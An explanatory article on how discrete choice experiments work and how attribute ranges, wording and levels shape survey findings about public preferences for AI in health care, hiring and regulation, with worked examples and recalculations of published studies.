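# How the ranges, wording and number of attribute levels shape stated public preferences about AI systems

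## How a choice experiment works

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few properties. Economists also call it a discrete choice experiment, and market researchers call it choice-based conjoint. From these choices, researchers estimate how much each property matters to people and how much of one they would give up to get more of another. The method is most useful where no record of real purchases exists, either because a product is not on sale yet or because people do not pay for it when they use it. Health economists use it to study publicly funded care, and researchers now use it to study what the public wants from AI systems.

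Researchers call a property such as waiting time an attribute. Its levels are the values it can take in the survey, such as "one day" and "six days", and its range is the distance between the lowest and highest levels. The research team chooses the attributes, levels and ranges before the survey begins, so the results reflect the team's decisions as well as the public's wishes.

### Where the method came from

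In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that consumers value a good for its characteristics rather than for the good itself. In the early 1970s the marketing researchers Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced conjoint analysis, a survey tool built on a similar idea, and companies came to use it to forecast demand and design products (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto 2014, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*).

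The statistical model came from Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel memorial prize in economics. In the early 1970s, his team used it to forecast how many commuters would take BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system then under construction. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and the number who would still take the bus.

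The BART model was based on trips people had actually made. In the early 1980s, Jordan Louviere and colleagues extended the approach to hypothetical options in marketing and transport research, according to the tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* (Szinay, Cameron and colleagues, 2021). Health economists later adopted it and had published 626 choice experiments on health care by February 2016, according to *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass and colleagues, 2018).

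### One question, worked through

Suppose a health service is considering an AI tool that examines photographs of skin marks for signs of cancer. (The example is fictional, and so are its numbers.) A respondent sees this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 95 in 100 | 85 in 100 |
| Wait for the result | 6 days | 1 day |
| A doctor checks the result | No | Yes |

The respondent picks one tool and moves on to another pair. Across the survey, accuracy takes the levels 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent, the wait is 1, 3 or 6 days, and the doctor's check is either included or not. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible tools and 276 possible pairs, too many for one person, so researchers show a selection. Szinay and colleagues were planning a survey about apps for quitting smoking, with 432 possible apps. They used software to pick 96, arranged these in 48 pairs and gave each participant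 12 of the pairs.

To turn choices into numbers, economists assume that every option has a utility for every person, a number that stands for how attractive the person finds it, and that people choose the option with the highest utility. The utility *U* has a part *V* that the researcher can compute from the attributes and a random part *ε*:

*U* = *V* + *ε*

*V* = 0.10 × accuracy in percent − 0.20 × days of waiting + 0.50 if a doctor checks

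The three multipliers are the preference weights. A preference weight is the estimated change in an option's attractiveness when an attribute changes by one unit or one level. Here each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.10, and each extra day of waiting takes away 0.20. For the two tools:

*V*(A) = 9.5 − 1.2 + 0 = 8.3

*V*(B) = 8.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 8.8

Tool B scores higher, but not everyone will choose it, because people's choices also depend on things the researcher did not measure, which *ε* represents. Early psychologists of choice, such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, thought choice itself was partly random. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as fully determined and used randomness to represent what the analyst does not know (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*).

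If the random parts are independent of each other and follow a certain distribution (the Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution), the probability that a respondent picks B has a simple form, the logit formula:

*P*(B) = exp(*V*(B)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))] = exp(8.8) / [exp(8.3) + exp(8.8)] = 0.62

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. So 62 percent of respondents should choose B and 38 percent A. The totals of 8.3 and 8.8 mean nothing by themselves. Adding 100 to both would leave the probability where it was, and only the gap of 0.5 counts.

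Researchers run this calculation backwards, estimating the weights from the choices. If 62 people in 100 choose B, the gap must be about ln(62/38) = 0.49. Researchers cannot tell from one pair which of the three attributes produced the gap, but they can from a few dozen different pairs. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. This analysis is called the conditional logit, and *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), a guide from the health-economics society ISPOR, lists it among the most common.

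The weighted sum is a simplification because it treats the step from 80 to 81 percent accuracy as worth exactly as much as the step from 94 to 95. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016) warn in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* that constant weights can be a local approximation at best.

### Importance scores and trade-off rates

The weight of 0.10 is per percentage point of accuracy and the weight of 0.20 is per day of waiting, so they don't show that waiting matters twice as much as accuracy. Researchers have two common ways to handle this.

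An importance score is an attribute's best-to-worst difference in attractiveness, divided by the sum of these differences over all attributes:

| Attribute | Levels | Preference weight | Best-to-worst difference | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 to 95% | 0.10 per point | 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 | 1.5 / 3.0 = 50% |
| Waiting time | 1 to 6 days | −0.20 per day | 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 = 33% |
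| Doctor's check | no, yes | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 3.0 = 17% |

The importance score ranks the differences included in the survey, although much of its appeal is that it is easy to read as a ranking of what people care about. Widening an attribute's range raises its score even when its weight stays the same. Gonzalez (2019), in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*, adds that importance measures change with how researchers elicit preferences and with the context of the questions.

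*Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* shows how much the elicitation method can matter. In this study, doctors completed a choice experiment and also rated the importance of seven attributes directly. The ratings were nearly equal, with fetal safety getting 16 percent of the total and no attribute getting less than 12 percent. In the importance scores calculated from the hypothetical choices, fetal safety got 71 percent. The likely reason, given by Mühlbacher and colleagues, is that a rating involves no sacrifice, so respondents can call everything important. The choices are probably the better guide here, but the 71 percent still depends on the particular levels of safety that the doctors saw.

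The other measure, the trade-off rate, is how much of one attribute people give up for a unit of another. It is a ratio of preference weights (leaving out the minus sign):

accuracy against waiting: 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 days per percentage point

doctor's check against waiting: 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 days

On these numbers, people would wait half a day longer for one more point of accuracy, and two and a half days longer to have a doctor check the result. When people give up money instead of time, the trade-off rate is their willingness to pay. Genie, Ryan and Krucien (2023), in *Keeping an eye on cost*, asked people in Aberdeen to choose between appointments with a general practitioner priced from £0 to £30. Respondents were willing to pay £3.75 to wait one day less and £15.80 to choose their doctor. Dividing £15.80 by £3.75 shows that they valued choosing their doctor as much as waiting about 4.2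 days less. The longest difference in waiting in the survey was four days, so 4.2 days is slightly beyond the range respondents had to consider.

### The measure political scientists use

Political scientists mostly report the average marginal component effect. This is the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one level of an attribute replaces another, averaged over the other attributes shown.

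Tool A has a 38 percent chance of being chosen over tool B. Adding a doctor's check raises A's utility to 8.8, the same as B's, so its chance rises to 50 percent, a gain of 12 percentage points. The same check would add less against a much stronger or much weaker rival, because most people would already have a firm preference. The average marginal component effect of the doctor's check is the average gain over every combination of accuracy and waiting time and all 24 possible rivals, which is about 10 points.

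Researchers don't need the logit formula to estimate this effect from real data. If a computer has drawn the levels of each tool at random and independently, they can take the share of tools with a check that respondents chose and subtract the chosen share of those without one. Hainmueller and colleagues, who proposed the measure, see its main advantage as assuming little about how people decide. The average is valid whether respondents weigh everything up or follow a rule of thumb. It does require that earlier pairs do not affect later answers and that which option is on the left makes no difference. In their own test, 311 Americans each judged six pairs of presidential candidates. The eight attributes allowed 186,624 different candidates. Respondents can have seen only a tiny fraction of these, but random assignment still made it possible to estimate the averages.

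The average effect of an attribute depends on the mix of other attributes it is averaged over. If every tool in the invented survey had the same accuracy and waiting time, the effect of the doctor's check would be 12 points instead of 10, even though no one's preferences had changed. Hainmueller and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because researchers can choose a realistic mix, but it is often unclear which mix that should be.

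### Why raw weights from two groups are not comparable

The logit formula above omits the scale, a number that multiplies every *V* and is larger when the random part of utility is smaller. As the scale rises from zero, the share of people who pick the tool with the higher *V* rises from 50% towards 100%.

Analysts can estimate only the product of scale and weight from the choices, so by convention they set the scale to 1. This fixes the standard deviation of the random part at about 1.28 (from the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*). Each estimated weight therefore includes the true scale and measures an attribute's effect relative to the size of the random part.

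Suppose a second group of respondents has exactly the same values as the first but answers in a hurry, so that the random part is twice as spread out. Every estimated weight halves, to 0.05 for a point of accuracy, −0.10 for a day and 0.25 for the doctor's check. The share choosing B falls from 62 to 56 percent. The two groups care equally about accuracy, but an analyst who compared the raw weights would report that the second cares half as much. The trade-off rate is still half a day per point (0.05 / 0.10). Mühlbacher and colleagues show that a common multiplier cancels out of any ratio of weights. It also cancels out of importance scores, but not out of the average marginal component effect, which in this example drops from about 10 points to about 6.

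Researchers have often ignored the problem in published work. Of the 626 health studies that Wright and colleagues found, 278 compared groups. Only 18 percent of those discussed scale, and 7 percent used a formal method to deal with it. Among the studies that tested for a difference in scale, 65 percent found one, though researchers who already suspected a difference may have been more likely to test. One such test, by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, multiplies all of one group's weights by the single factor that best fits them to the other group's, then checks whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. Davis, Burton and Kragt use five worked examples in *Discrete choice models* to show that analysts can also misread the output of models that allow for differences in scale, and draw wrong conclusions about preferences.

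### What the designer decides

Designers first choose the attributes. Szinay and colleagues began with 14 factors that might affect whether people take up a health app and kept five, partly because they seemed important in interviews and partly because they were easy to measure and present. Studies typically use five to seven attributes. If designers leave out a factor, its influence goes into the random term, or respondents guess its value.

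Researchers next choose the range each attribute's levels will cover. Hardly anyone will care whether an app has 4.7 or 4.8 stars, and if the levels are that close together, respondents may ignore the attribute. Szinay and colleagues asked 34 people about prices and star ratings before setting their ranges. Researchers also decide how many levels to include within the range (Szinay and colleagues aimed for at least three per attribute) and how to word them. The same tool can be described as "95 in 100 correct" or "5 in 100 wrong". Hainmueller and colleagues listed "White" and "Caucasian" as separate levels of a candidate's race to test whether the word alone made a difference.

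Finally, designers decide whether to offer an opt-out, such as "neither of these". In the Aberdeen survey, the opt-out was not seeing a doctor about a cough that had lasted more than three weeks. Offering an opt-out is often realistic, because people can decline to download an app, for example. In the model, the opt-out is another option with its own utility. If "neither" has a *V* of 8.0 in the invented example, 48.6 percent choose B, 29.5 percent choose A and 21.9 percent choose neither.

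With the opt-out added, B's share is still 1.65 times A's. Under the logit formula, adding any third option leaves this ratio unchanged, which is not always realistic. A near copy of tool B should take most of its support from B, but under the formula it takes support from A and B in proportion to their shares. McFadden and others later developed models that relax this rule.

The opt-out also gives researchers less information, because a person who answers "neither" doesn't reveal how they would trade accuracy against waiting. Some surveys therefore include a follow-up question about which of the two options the person would take if they had to choose.

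## What choice experiments report people want from AI

Health researchers had published at least 28 choice experiments about AI by March 2026. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 27 English-language studies that reported them, all from 2021 or later. Seven studies come from China and six from Australia, and sample sizes range from 39 to more than 2,000 people. Most of the researchers surveyed the general public, and the rest surveyed patients or health professionals. The AI systems include skin-cancer apps, mental-health chatbots and programs for breast cancer screening.

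The experiments most often used six attributes, and each attribute had between two and six levels. In the Australian survey *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, for example, the AI's role ranged from assisting two specialists to working alone.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 163 attributes into categories. "Effectiveness" includes attributes such as diagnostic accuracy. "Presentation format" is a looser category that includes whether a chatbot looks like a human or a robot. They used importance scores to find the most and least important attribute in each of 30 application contexts, which are specific uses of AI for specific health problems. Effectiveness came first in 17 of the 30. Presentation format came last in nine and privacy in eight, though four of those eight come from a single Australian study.

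Effectiveness ranked first 17 times, far more often than chance would predict, since it made up only 17 percent of the attributes. The result is less one-sided when counted by study, because two studies supplied six of those first places. Effectiveness ranked first in 13 of the 21 studies that included it, and six other studies did not include it.

The evidence that people care little about usability is weaker. Usability attributes, which include presentation format, made up 37 percent of all attributes, so one of them would often have ranked last by chance. They ranked last in 47 percent of contexts. They also ranked first in four of the seven contexts where AI supports someone else's decision. German physicians, for example, cared most about how much time such a tool would save them.

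Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers fill their surveys with usability attributes while people mostly want AI that works. But they think narrow attribute ranges may have lowered the measured importance of usability in some studies. In one Chinese study, for example, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 percent, while the time to a diagnosis was 0, 15 or 30 minutes, so time could have little effect on people's choices.

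The reviewers also found that only 10 of the 27 studies stated which effects their design could identify, and 14 described how they randomised the survey. They note that researchers may have done these things without reporting them. A more serious gap is that 20 of the 28 experiments looked for differences in preferences between people, but only one analysed differences in scale, or how consistently people answered. Some of the reported disagreement about AI may therefore reflect differences in consistency rather than preference.

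### Denmark and Singapore

Two of the studies in the review put responsibility first. In the older one, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults about AI in hospitals. They drew the attributes from the literature and from two focus groups of five or six people, held in 2019. Each respondent answered 12 questions, choosing one of three AI systems or "None of these". These are the levels, with their preference weights in brackets:

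| Attribute | Levels | Published importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible for decision (1.90); system responsible (−1.90) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.11); not as explainable (−0.27); no explanation available (−0.84) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for biased decisions (0.60); not tested (−0.60) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.27); somewhat better (0.05); equally good (−0.32) | 6.6% |
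| Type of decision | Diagnostics (0.12); treatment planning (−0.12) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe disease only (0.06); less severe and very severe disease (−0.06) | 1.5% |

In Ploug and colleagues' choice experiment, performance ranked fourth in importance, far behind explanation. They recommend that public policy prioritize AI that leaves physicians responsible, can explain its decisions and has passed a test for discrimination.

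No respondent saw an AI that performed worse than a physician. The researchers left out that option because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt such a system, and they write that the small role of performance "arguably reflects the chosen levels of the performance attribute". They therefore conclude only that these three things matter most to the public if the AI is at least as good as a physician. A reader who sees only the percentages could easily get the impression that Danes don't much care whether medical AI is accurate.

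The levels were also vague. "Somewhat better" accuracy could mean one extra correct diagnosis in a hundred to one respondent and ten to another. The researchers considered giving accuracy as a percentage, but worried that this would be hard to understand and suggest false precision.

Respondents cared little about performance overall, but the most educated gave it more weight (0.66) than the least educated (0.18). If educated people answered more consistently, that difference in scale could produce such a gap, but it would have increased their other weights too. Ploug and colleagues found no significant difference by education in the weights for responsibility and explanation, so the gap for performance probably reflects a real difference in preferences.

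Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish survey for Singapore. Between August and October 2023, 596 members of a university's survey panel completed it. The attributes and the number of levels stayed the same, and again none of the AI systems described was worse than a doctor. The wording changed slightly. For example, "significantly better" became "much better", and the AI made "suggestions" instead of decisions.

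The published scores from the two countries are not directly comparable. The Danish ones divide each attribute's highest weight by the sum of the highest weights, whereas Toh and colleagues used best-to-worst differences, the usual method. Recalculating the Danish scores from best-to-worst differences gives this comparison:

| Attribute | Denmark, recalculated | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 48% | 31.5% |
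| Explanation | 25% | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | 15% | 15.9% |
| Performance | 7% | about 9% |
| Type of decision | 3% | about 5% |
| Severity of disease | 1.5% | about 11% |

The same three attributes rank highest in Denmark and Singapore, in the same order. This is useful evidence that the Danish top three was not specific to one sample or to the period before ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence that people everywhere care little about performance. Both surveys used the same levels, so comparing them cannot show how much the levels affected the results. If performance scored low in Denmark because the AI was always at least as good as a doctor, it would score low in Singapore for the same reason.

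The differences between the countries are also hard to interpret. Responsibility looks far more important to Danes, and severity far more important to Singaporeans, but part of this may come from how the scores were calculated. The Danish scores are based on respondents' average weights. Suppose half the respondents want AI only for minor illnesses and the other half, just as strongly, want it for serious ones as well. The average weight of severity is then zero, and so is its score. If researchers instead score each person separately and then average the scores, severity scores above zero because everyone cares about it. Toh and colleagues report how the Singaporean scores vary with respondents' age, which suggests that they calculated them person by person. Because scores add up to 100 percent, a higher score for severity also leaves less for responsibility.

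Toh and colleagues also report that Singaporeans had a stronger preference for explainability than for doctors' responsibility, even though responsibility had the higher importance score (31.5 versus 27.7). They base this on the single most attractive level, an AI whose suggestions "can be explained like a doctor's". But responsibility had two levels and explainability had three. In the Danish results, each attribute's weights add up to zero, so the better of two levels always gets exactly half of the best-to-worst difference. The best of the three explanation levels got 57 percent of its attribute's best-to-worst difference. If the Singapore weights followed the same pattern, the top levels of the two attributes would be almost exactly tied at about 15.8 (57 percent of 27.7 and half of 31.5).

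Culture may explain some of the differences, but the surveys used different wording and panels and took place years apart. Toh and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes important to Danes might not be the right ones for Singapore.

In other studies, people put performance first. Toh and colleagues cite an American study in which people valued AI they could interpret but preferred accuracy when they had to choose. Ploug and colleagues cite a survey in which industry experts choosing AI for aircraft turbine maintenance gave performance 61 percent of the weight and explainability 20 percent.

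### Radiation therapy

Before a cancer patient has radiation therapy, staff outline the healthy organs on a scan so that the treatment can avoid them. AI can do much of this work. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked 82 professionals in Australia, mostly radiation therapists and medical physicists, what they would want from it. Each answered 12 questions about pairs of systems with these attributes:

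- **Accuracy of the outlines:** reduced, the same or improved, compared with manual work
- **Automation:** a clinician checks and signs off, or the system works autonomously
- **Explanation:** none (a "black box"), basic or in-depth
- **Compatibility:** separate from existing software, or fully integrated
- **Workload per patient:** 30 minutes longer, no change, 30 minutes saved or 60 minutes saved

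In their summary, the researchers rank time savings first, then explanations, then improved accuracy. They compared each level with a baseline, which for accuracy was "the same as manual". Saving 60 minutes had a weight of 1.63, either kind of explanation 1.46, and improved accuracy 1.15.

But reduced accuracy had a weight of −3.58, more than twice the size of any of these. Measured from the worst level to the best, accuracy accounts for 44 percent of the total importance and workload for 26 percent. So these professionals would welcome a system that saves time, but most of all they want to avoid a less accurate one. A hospital could buy different products depending on which of these findings it followed.

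Lewandowska and colleagues also expressed the value of the attributes in minutes saved. An autonomous system would have to save 32 minutes per patient to make up for the lack of a clinician's check, and a system with reduced accuracy would have to save 111 minutes. The second figure is an extrapolation, because no system in the survey saved more than 60 minutes and the largest possible difference between two systems was 90 minutes.

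Another reason to doubt the 111 minutes is that a single trade-off rate treats every minute saved as equally valuable. The first half hour saved had a weight of 1.16, but the second added only 0.47. If each further half hour also added 0.47, offsetting reduced accuracy would require saving about three hours. Some of these professionals may not accept reduced accuracy for any amount of time saved.

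In a second study, *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, Lewandowska, Street and colleagues surveyed 533 people representative of the Australian public. The attributes were accuracy, autonomy, out-of-pocket cost, treatment timelines and data privacy. Like the professionals, the public preferred accurate systems and wanted clinicians to oversee them. Zhang and colleagues report that people would pay about US$79 for a system that assists clinicians instead of an autonomous one, the highest figure for any attribute in the study. The lowest was about US$2, for a feature of how the AI uses their data. The respondents fell into four groups with different priorities, so the average view may match few individuals exactly.

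### Hiring

Unlike people in the medical surveys, who choose AI that might help them, job applicants face AI that might reject them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American job seekers through the survey platform Prolific and showed each eight pairs of hiring systems. For each pair, respondents had to choose which system they would rather have evaluate them and could not refuse both.

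The table gives average marginal component effects, the measure political scientists use, in percentage points:

| Change in the hiring system | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants instead of about 30% | +28.5 |
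| Human re-review after rejection available | +15.6 |
| Human option from the start available | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation instead of none | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit available | +6.8 |

Involving a human raised support about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent, but a smaller cut would have less effect. Each percentage point cut added about 1.4 points of support, so a cut of five percentage points would add about 7, roughly as much as a bias audit.

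Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people value a right to appeal. If people value it only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the AI makes more of them. They varied the AI's error rate between 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the value of an appeal hardly changed. The same was true of the bias audit and the option of a human evaluation from the start. For all three, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 5 points, a limit they had set in advance.

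They infer that people value these procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because being heard is a form of respect. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Respondents learned only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked. Someone who reads that a company wrongly rejects 30 percent of good applicants may reasonably doubt that its appeals are any better. Unlike real appeals, those in the survey also involved no delay or effort, so the 15.6 points may overstate how much people want one.

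### Regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to study laws instead of products. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three attributes with two levels each:

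- **Objective:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms
- **Level:** national or international

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred rules made by governments to rules made by firms, and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

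Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments, including that of the United States, are at odds with what citizens want. The results support a preference for safety as a stated purpose, but neither level specified an amount, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure how much innovation people would give up, or for how much safety. A respondent who picked "safety" might have had in mind anything from a warning label to a ban.

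Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents picked the proposal in the first column 56 percent of the time, whatever it contained. This layout effect should not bias the estimates, because each attribute level appeared equally often in both columns. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences only slightly stronger.

The order of the topics made more difference. The researchers randomised whether people saw the workplace, policing or warfare first. The preference for government rules was 4 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. These shifts are about as large as the average preference, which implies that people had almost no preference between governments and firms in the first block. The headline result averages all three blocks, but a citizen who hears about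 one proposal at a time is probably more like a respondent in the first block. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the attributes in their hiring survey and found that the order made almost no difference to the results. Neither team randomly varied the range, number of levels or wording between respondents. All the job seekers saw error rates between 10 and 30 percent, and all the Danes and Singaporeans saw AI at least as good as a doctor.

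## Why importance rankings depend on the range of levels

If every unit of an attribute is worth the same, the importance score of attribute *k* is

score(*k*) = |*w*ₖ| × *r*ₖ / (|*w*₁| × *r*₁ + |*w*₂| × *r*₂ + …)

where *w* is a preference weight and *r* is a range. The weights come from the respondents and the ranges from the researchers. In the invented survey about skin-checking tools, accuracy ran from 80 to 95 percent and came first with a score of 50 percent. If it had run from 90 to 95 percent, its best-to-worst difference would have been 0.5 instead of 1.5. Waiting time would then have come first with 50 percent, and accuracy would have tied with the doctor's check at 25 percent, although nobody's preferences had changed.

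### Breast screening in Australia

The same thing can happen with real data. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, published in 2025, Alison Pearce and colleagues asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between pairs of screening programs that use AI. These are the best-to-worst differences, calculated from the published weights:

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Difference |
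|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI alone | Two specialists who both see the AI's results | 1.153 |
| Ownership | International company, for profit | Australian Department of Health, not for profit | 0.840 |
| Accuracy | Better than 75% of radiologists | Better than all radiologists | 25 × 0.022 = 0.55 |
| Waiting time | 14 days | 2 days | 12 × 0.030 = 0.36 |
| Representativeness | AI represents about half of women | AI represents all women | 0.231 |
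| Privacy | Data used for the woman's own care or for research | Data also used to improve the AI | 0.034 |

Accuracy here means the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms, so an AI at 75 is more accurate than three quarters of radiologists, which is different from being right 75 percent of the time. The differences between the privacy levels are so small that their odd-looking order is probably due to chance.

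The next table shows importance scores calculated from the differences, first with the levels that respondents saw and then with two changes. One change extends the accuracy range down to 50. The other removes the level "AI alone", which leaves triage as the least preferred role for AI. In triage, specialists examine only the women whom the AI does not classify as very low risk.

| Attribute | As surveyed | Accuracy from 50 to 100 | Without "AI alone" | Both changes |
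|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | **36.4%** | **31.0%** | 23.8% | 19.7% |
| Ownership | 26.5% | 22.6% | **31.8%** | 26.3% |
| Accuracy | 17.4% | 29.6% | 20.8% | **34.5%** |
| Waiting time | 11.4% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| Representativeness | 7.3% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The preference weights are the same in every column, but the role of AI, ownership and accuracy each rank first in at least one. A newspaper could therefore use data from the same 802 people to report that women care most about keeping doctors involved, about public ownership or about accuracy.

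Pearce and colleagues considered AI alone an unlikely policy but included it to make respondents face trade-offs and to capture the full spectrum of preferences. Those reasons justify putting the level in the survey, but not counting it in a ranking meant for policymakers. A health department that has ruled out AI alone should use the third column of scores, where ownership comes first. Recalculating the scores without AI alone is fairly safe because respondents saw all the remaining levels.

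Extending the accuracy range is riskier because nobody in the survey saw an AI below 75. We have to assume that each point between 50 and 75 is worth as much as each point above 75. But an AI at 50 is only as good as an average radiologist, and earlier focus groups found that Australian women expect strong evidence that AI outperforms the current system before it is introduced. They might therefore dislike a fall from 75 to 50 more than the weights imply.

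A much smaller extension would also have changed the ranking. Accuracy overtakes ownership once its range exceeds 38 points (0.840 / 0.022), and it overtakes the role of AI at 52 points. Elsewhere in their paper, Pearce and colleagues assume that current AI is more accurate than 62 percent of radiologists. If they had used 62 as the lowest level in the survey, accuracy and ownership would have been nearly tied, at 0.836 and 0.840.

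Sampling error doesn't explain these reversals. With the levels as surveyed, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy is a difference of 0.65, which is below the lower end for ownership, 0.73. But when accuracy runs from 50 to 100, its score is too close to the score for the role of AI to tell which is higher.

Attributes described in words also have a range, even though it can't be measured in points or days. Privacy came last in this survey, but all three of its levels were mild. The data was used for the woman's own care, to improve services or research, or to improve the AI, and was non-identifiable in the last two cases. No program sold data or shared women's names. The result is good evidence that respondents didn't mind these uses, but it tells us very little about how much they value privacy in general.

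The top-ranked attribute is more stable within groups of respondents who have similar preferences. Pearce and colleagues statistically sorted respondents into three such groups. Accuracy ranks first in one group (40 percent of respondents), the role of AI in another (42 percent) and ownership in the third (18 percent), and each stays first in all four versions of the table. In the second group, the role of AI has a best-to-worst difference of 2.96. Removing "AI alone" reduces this to 1.39, which is still above the 0.95 for accuracy with the wider range. The overall ranking changes more easily because it averages groups with different preferences. The third group's result is the least certain, since its weights are very imprecise and imply that its members prefer less accurate AI.

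### How the review recorded this study

Zhang and colleagues' review of AI choice experiments lists effectiveness, the category that includes accuracy, as the most important attribute in the Australian study. When a study did not report importance scores, they say they calculated them from the difference between each attribute's best and worst levels. For the Australian study, that method ranks the role of AI first and accuracy third. The review's ranking may come from the group that cared most about accuracy, since Pearce and colleagues published scores only for separate groups. Correcting it would reduce the number of contexts in which effectiveness ranks first from 17 to 16 out of 30, so the review's main finding would not change.

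Zhang and colleagues also report that respondents would wait 0.7 minutes for each extra percentage point of accuracy. The number is right, but the unit should be days (0.022 / 0.030 = 0.73 days, or about 18 hours). Because of this error, a reader of the review could conclude that women would hardly wait at all for a more accurate result.

The original paper contains a different error. Its text equates five extra points of accuracy with an additional week of waiting, but the published weights give 3.7 days, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The paper's other waiting-time figures match its weights to within a day.

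### Narrow and wide ranges in a Chinese survey

Zhang and colleagues took their example of a narrow range from the survey in *Patients’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021). The survey offered diagnoses by AI, clinicians or both, and the analysis covers 428 people who gave complete answers. Accuracy here means the share of correct diagnoses.

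Liu and colleagues estimated a separate utility for each level, so it is possible to narrow the accuracy range without assuming anything about levels that respondents didn't see:

| Attribute | Accuracy from 60 to 100%, as surveyed | Accuracy from 80 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **39.3%** | 25.0% |
| Expense (¥0 to ¥250) | 21.7% | **26.8%** |
| AI, clinician or both | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Waiting time before the appointment | 10.6% | 13.0% |
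| Follow-up | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| Time needed for the diagnosis (0 to 30 minutes) | 1.9% | 2.3% |

Cost would rank slightly above accuracy for a hospital choosing between products that are all at least 80 percent accurate. The original ranking applies to a wider range of options, including a service that is only 60 percent accurate.

The narrow range of diagnosis times is a less convincing explanation for that attribute's low score. A wider range would raise the score in proportion if people slightly disliked every extra minute, but respondents slightly preferred 15 or 30 minutes to an instant diagnosis, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that some people find a longer diagnosis more trustworthy. Respondents might well have objected to a diagnosis that took a week, but the results show no steady trend from which to predict that.

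In *Patients’ preferences for primary health care*, Kleij, Tangermann and colleagues (2017) found similar difficulties in a review of 18 choice experiments about primary care. Twelve included the wait for an appointment, but the levels they used differed widely. Kleij and colleagues warn that a different range would probably have changed the results, and that the studies cannot be compared directly. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a high rank. Waiting ranked first in an American study where the only levels were "same day" and "1 day or longer", but not in a European study where the wait could be three weeks. However, "1 day or longer" left the American respondents free to imagine a long delay.

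Kleij and colleagues identified the most important attribute in each study by the size of its regression coefficient, the preference weight. This avoids multiplying by the attribute's range of levels but makes the ranking depend on the unit each attribute is measured in. In the Australian survey, this method would rank accuracy last, because its weight of 0.022 is for a single point of accuracy.

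### When trade-off rates survive a change of range

A trade-off rate is a ratio of weights, so the range does not enter the calculation. An extra point of accuracy is worth 0.73 days of waiting in all four versions of the Australian ranking. This makes trade-off rates more useful than importance scores for comparing surveys with different ranges.

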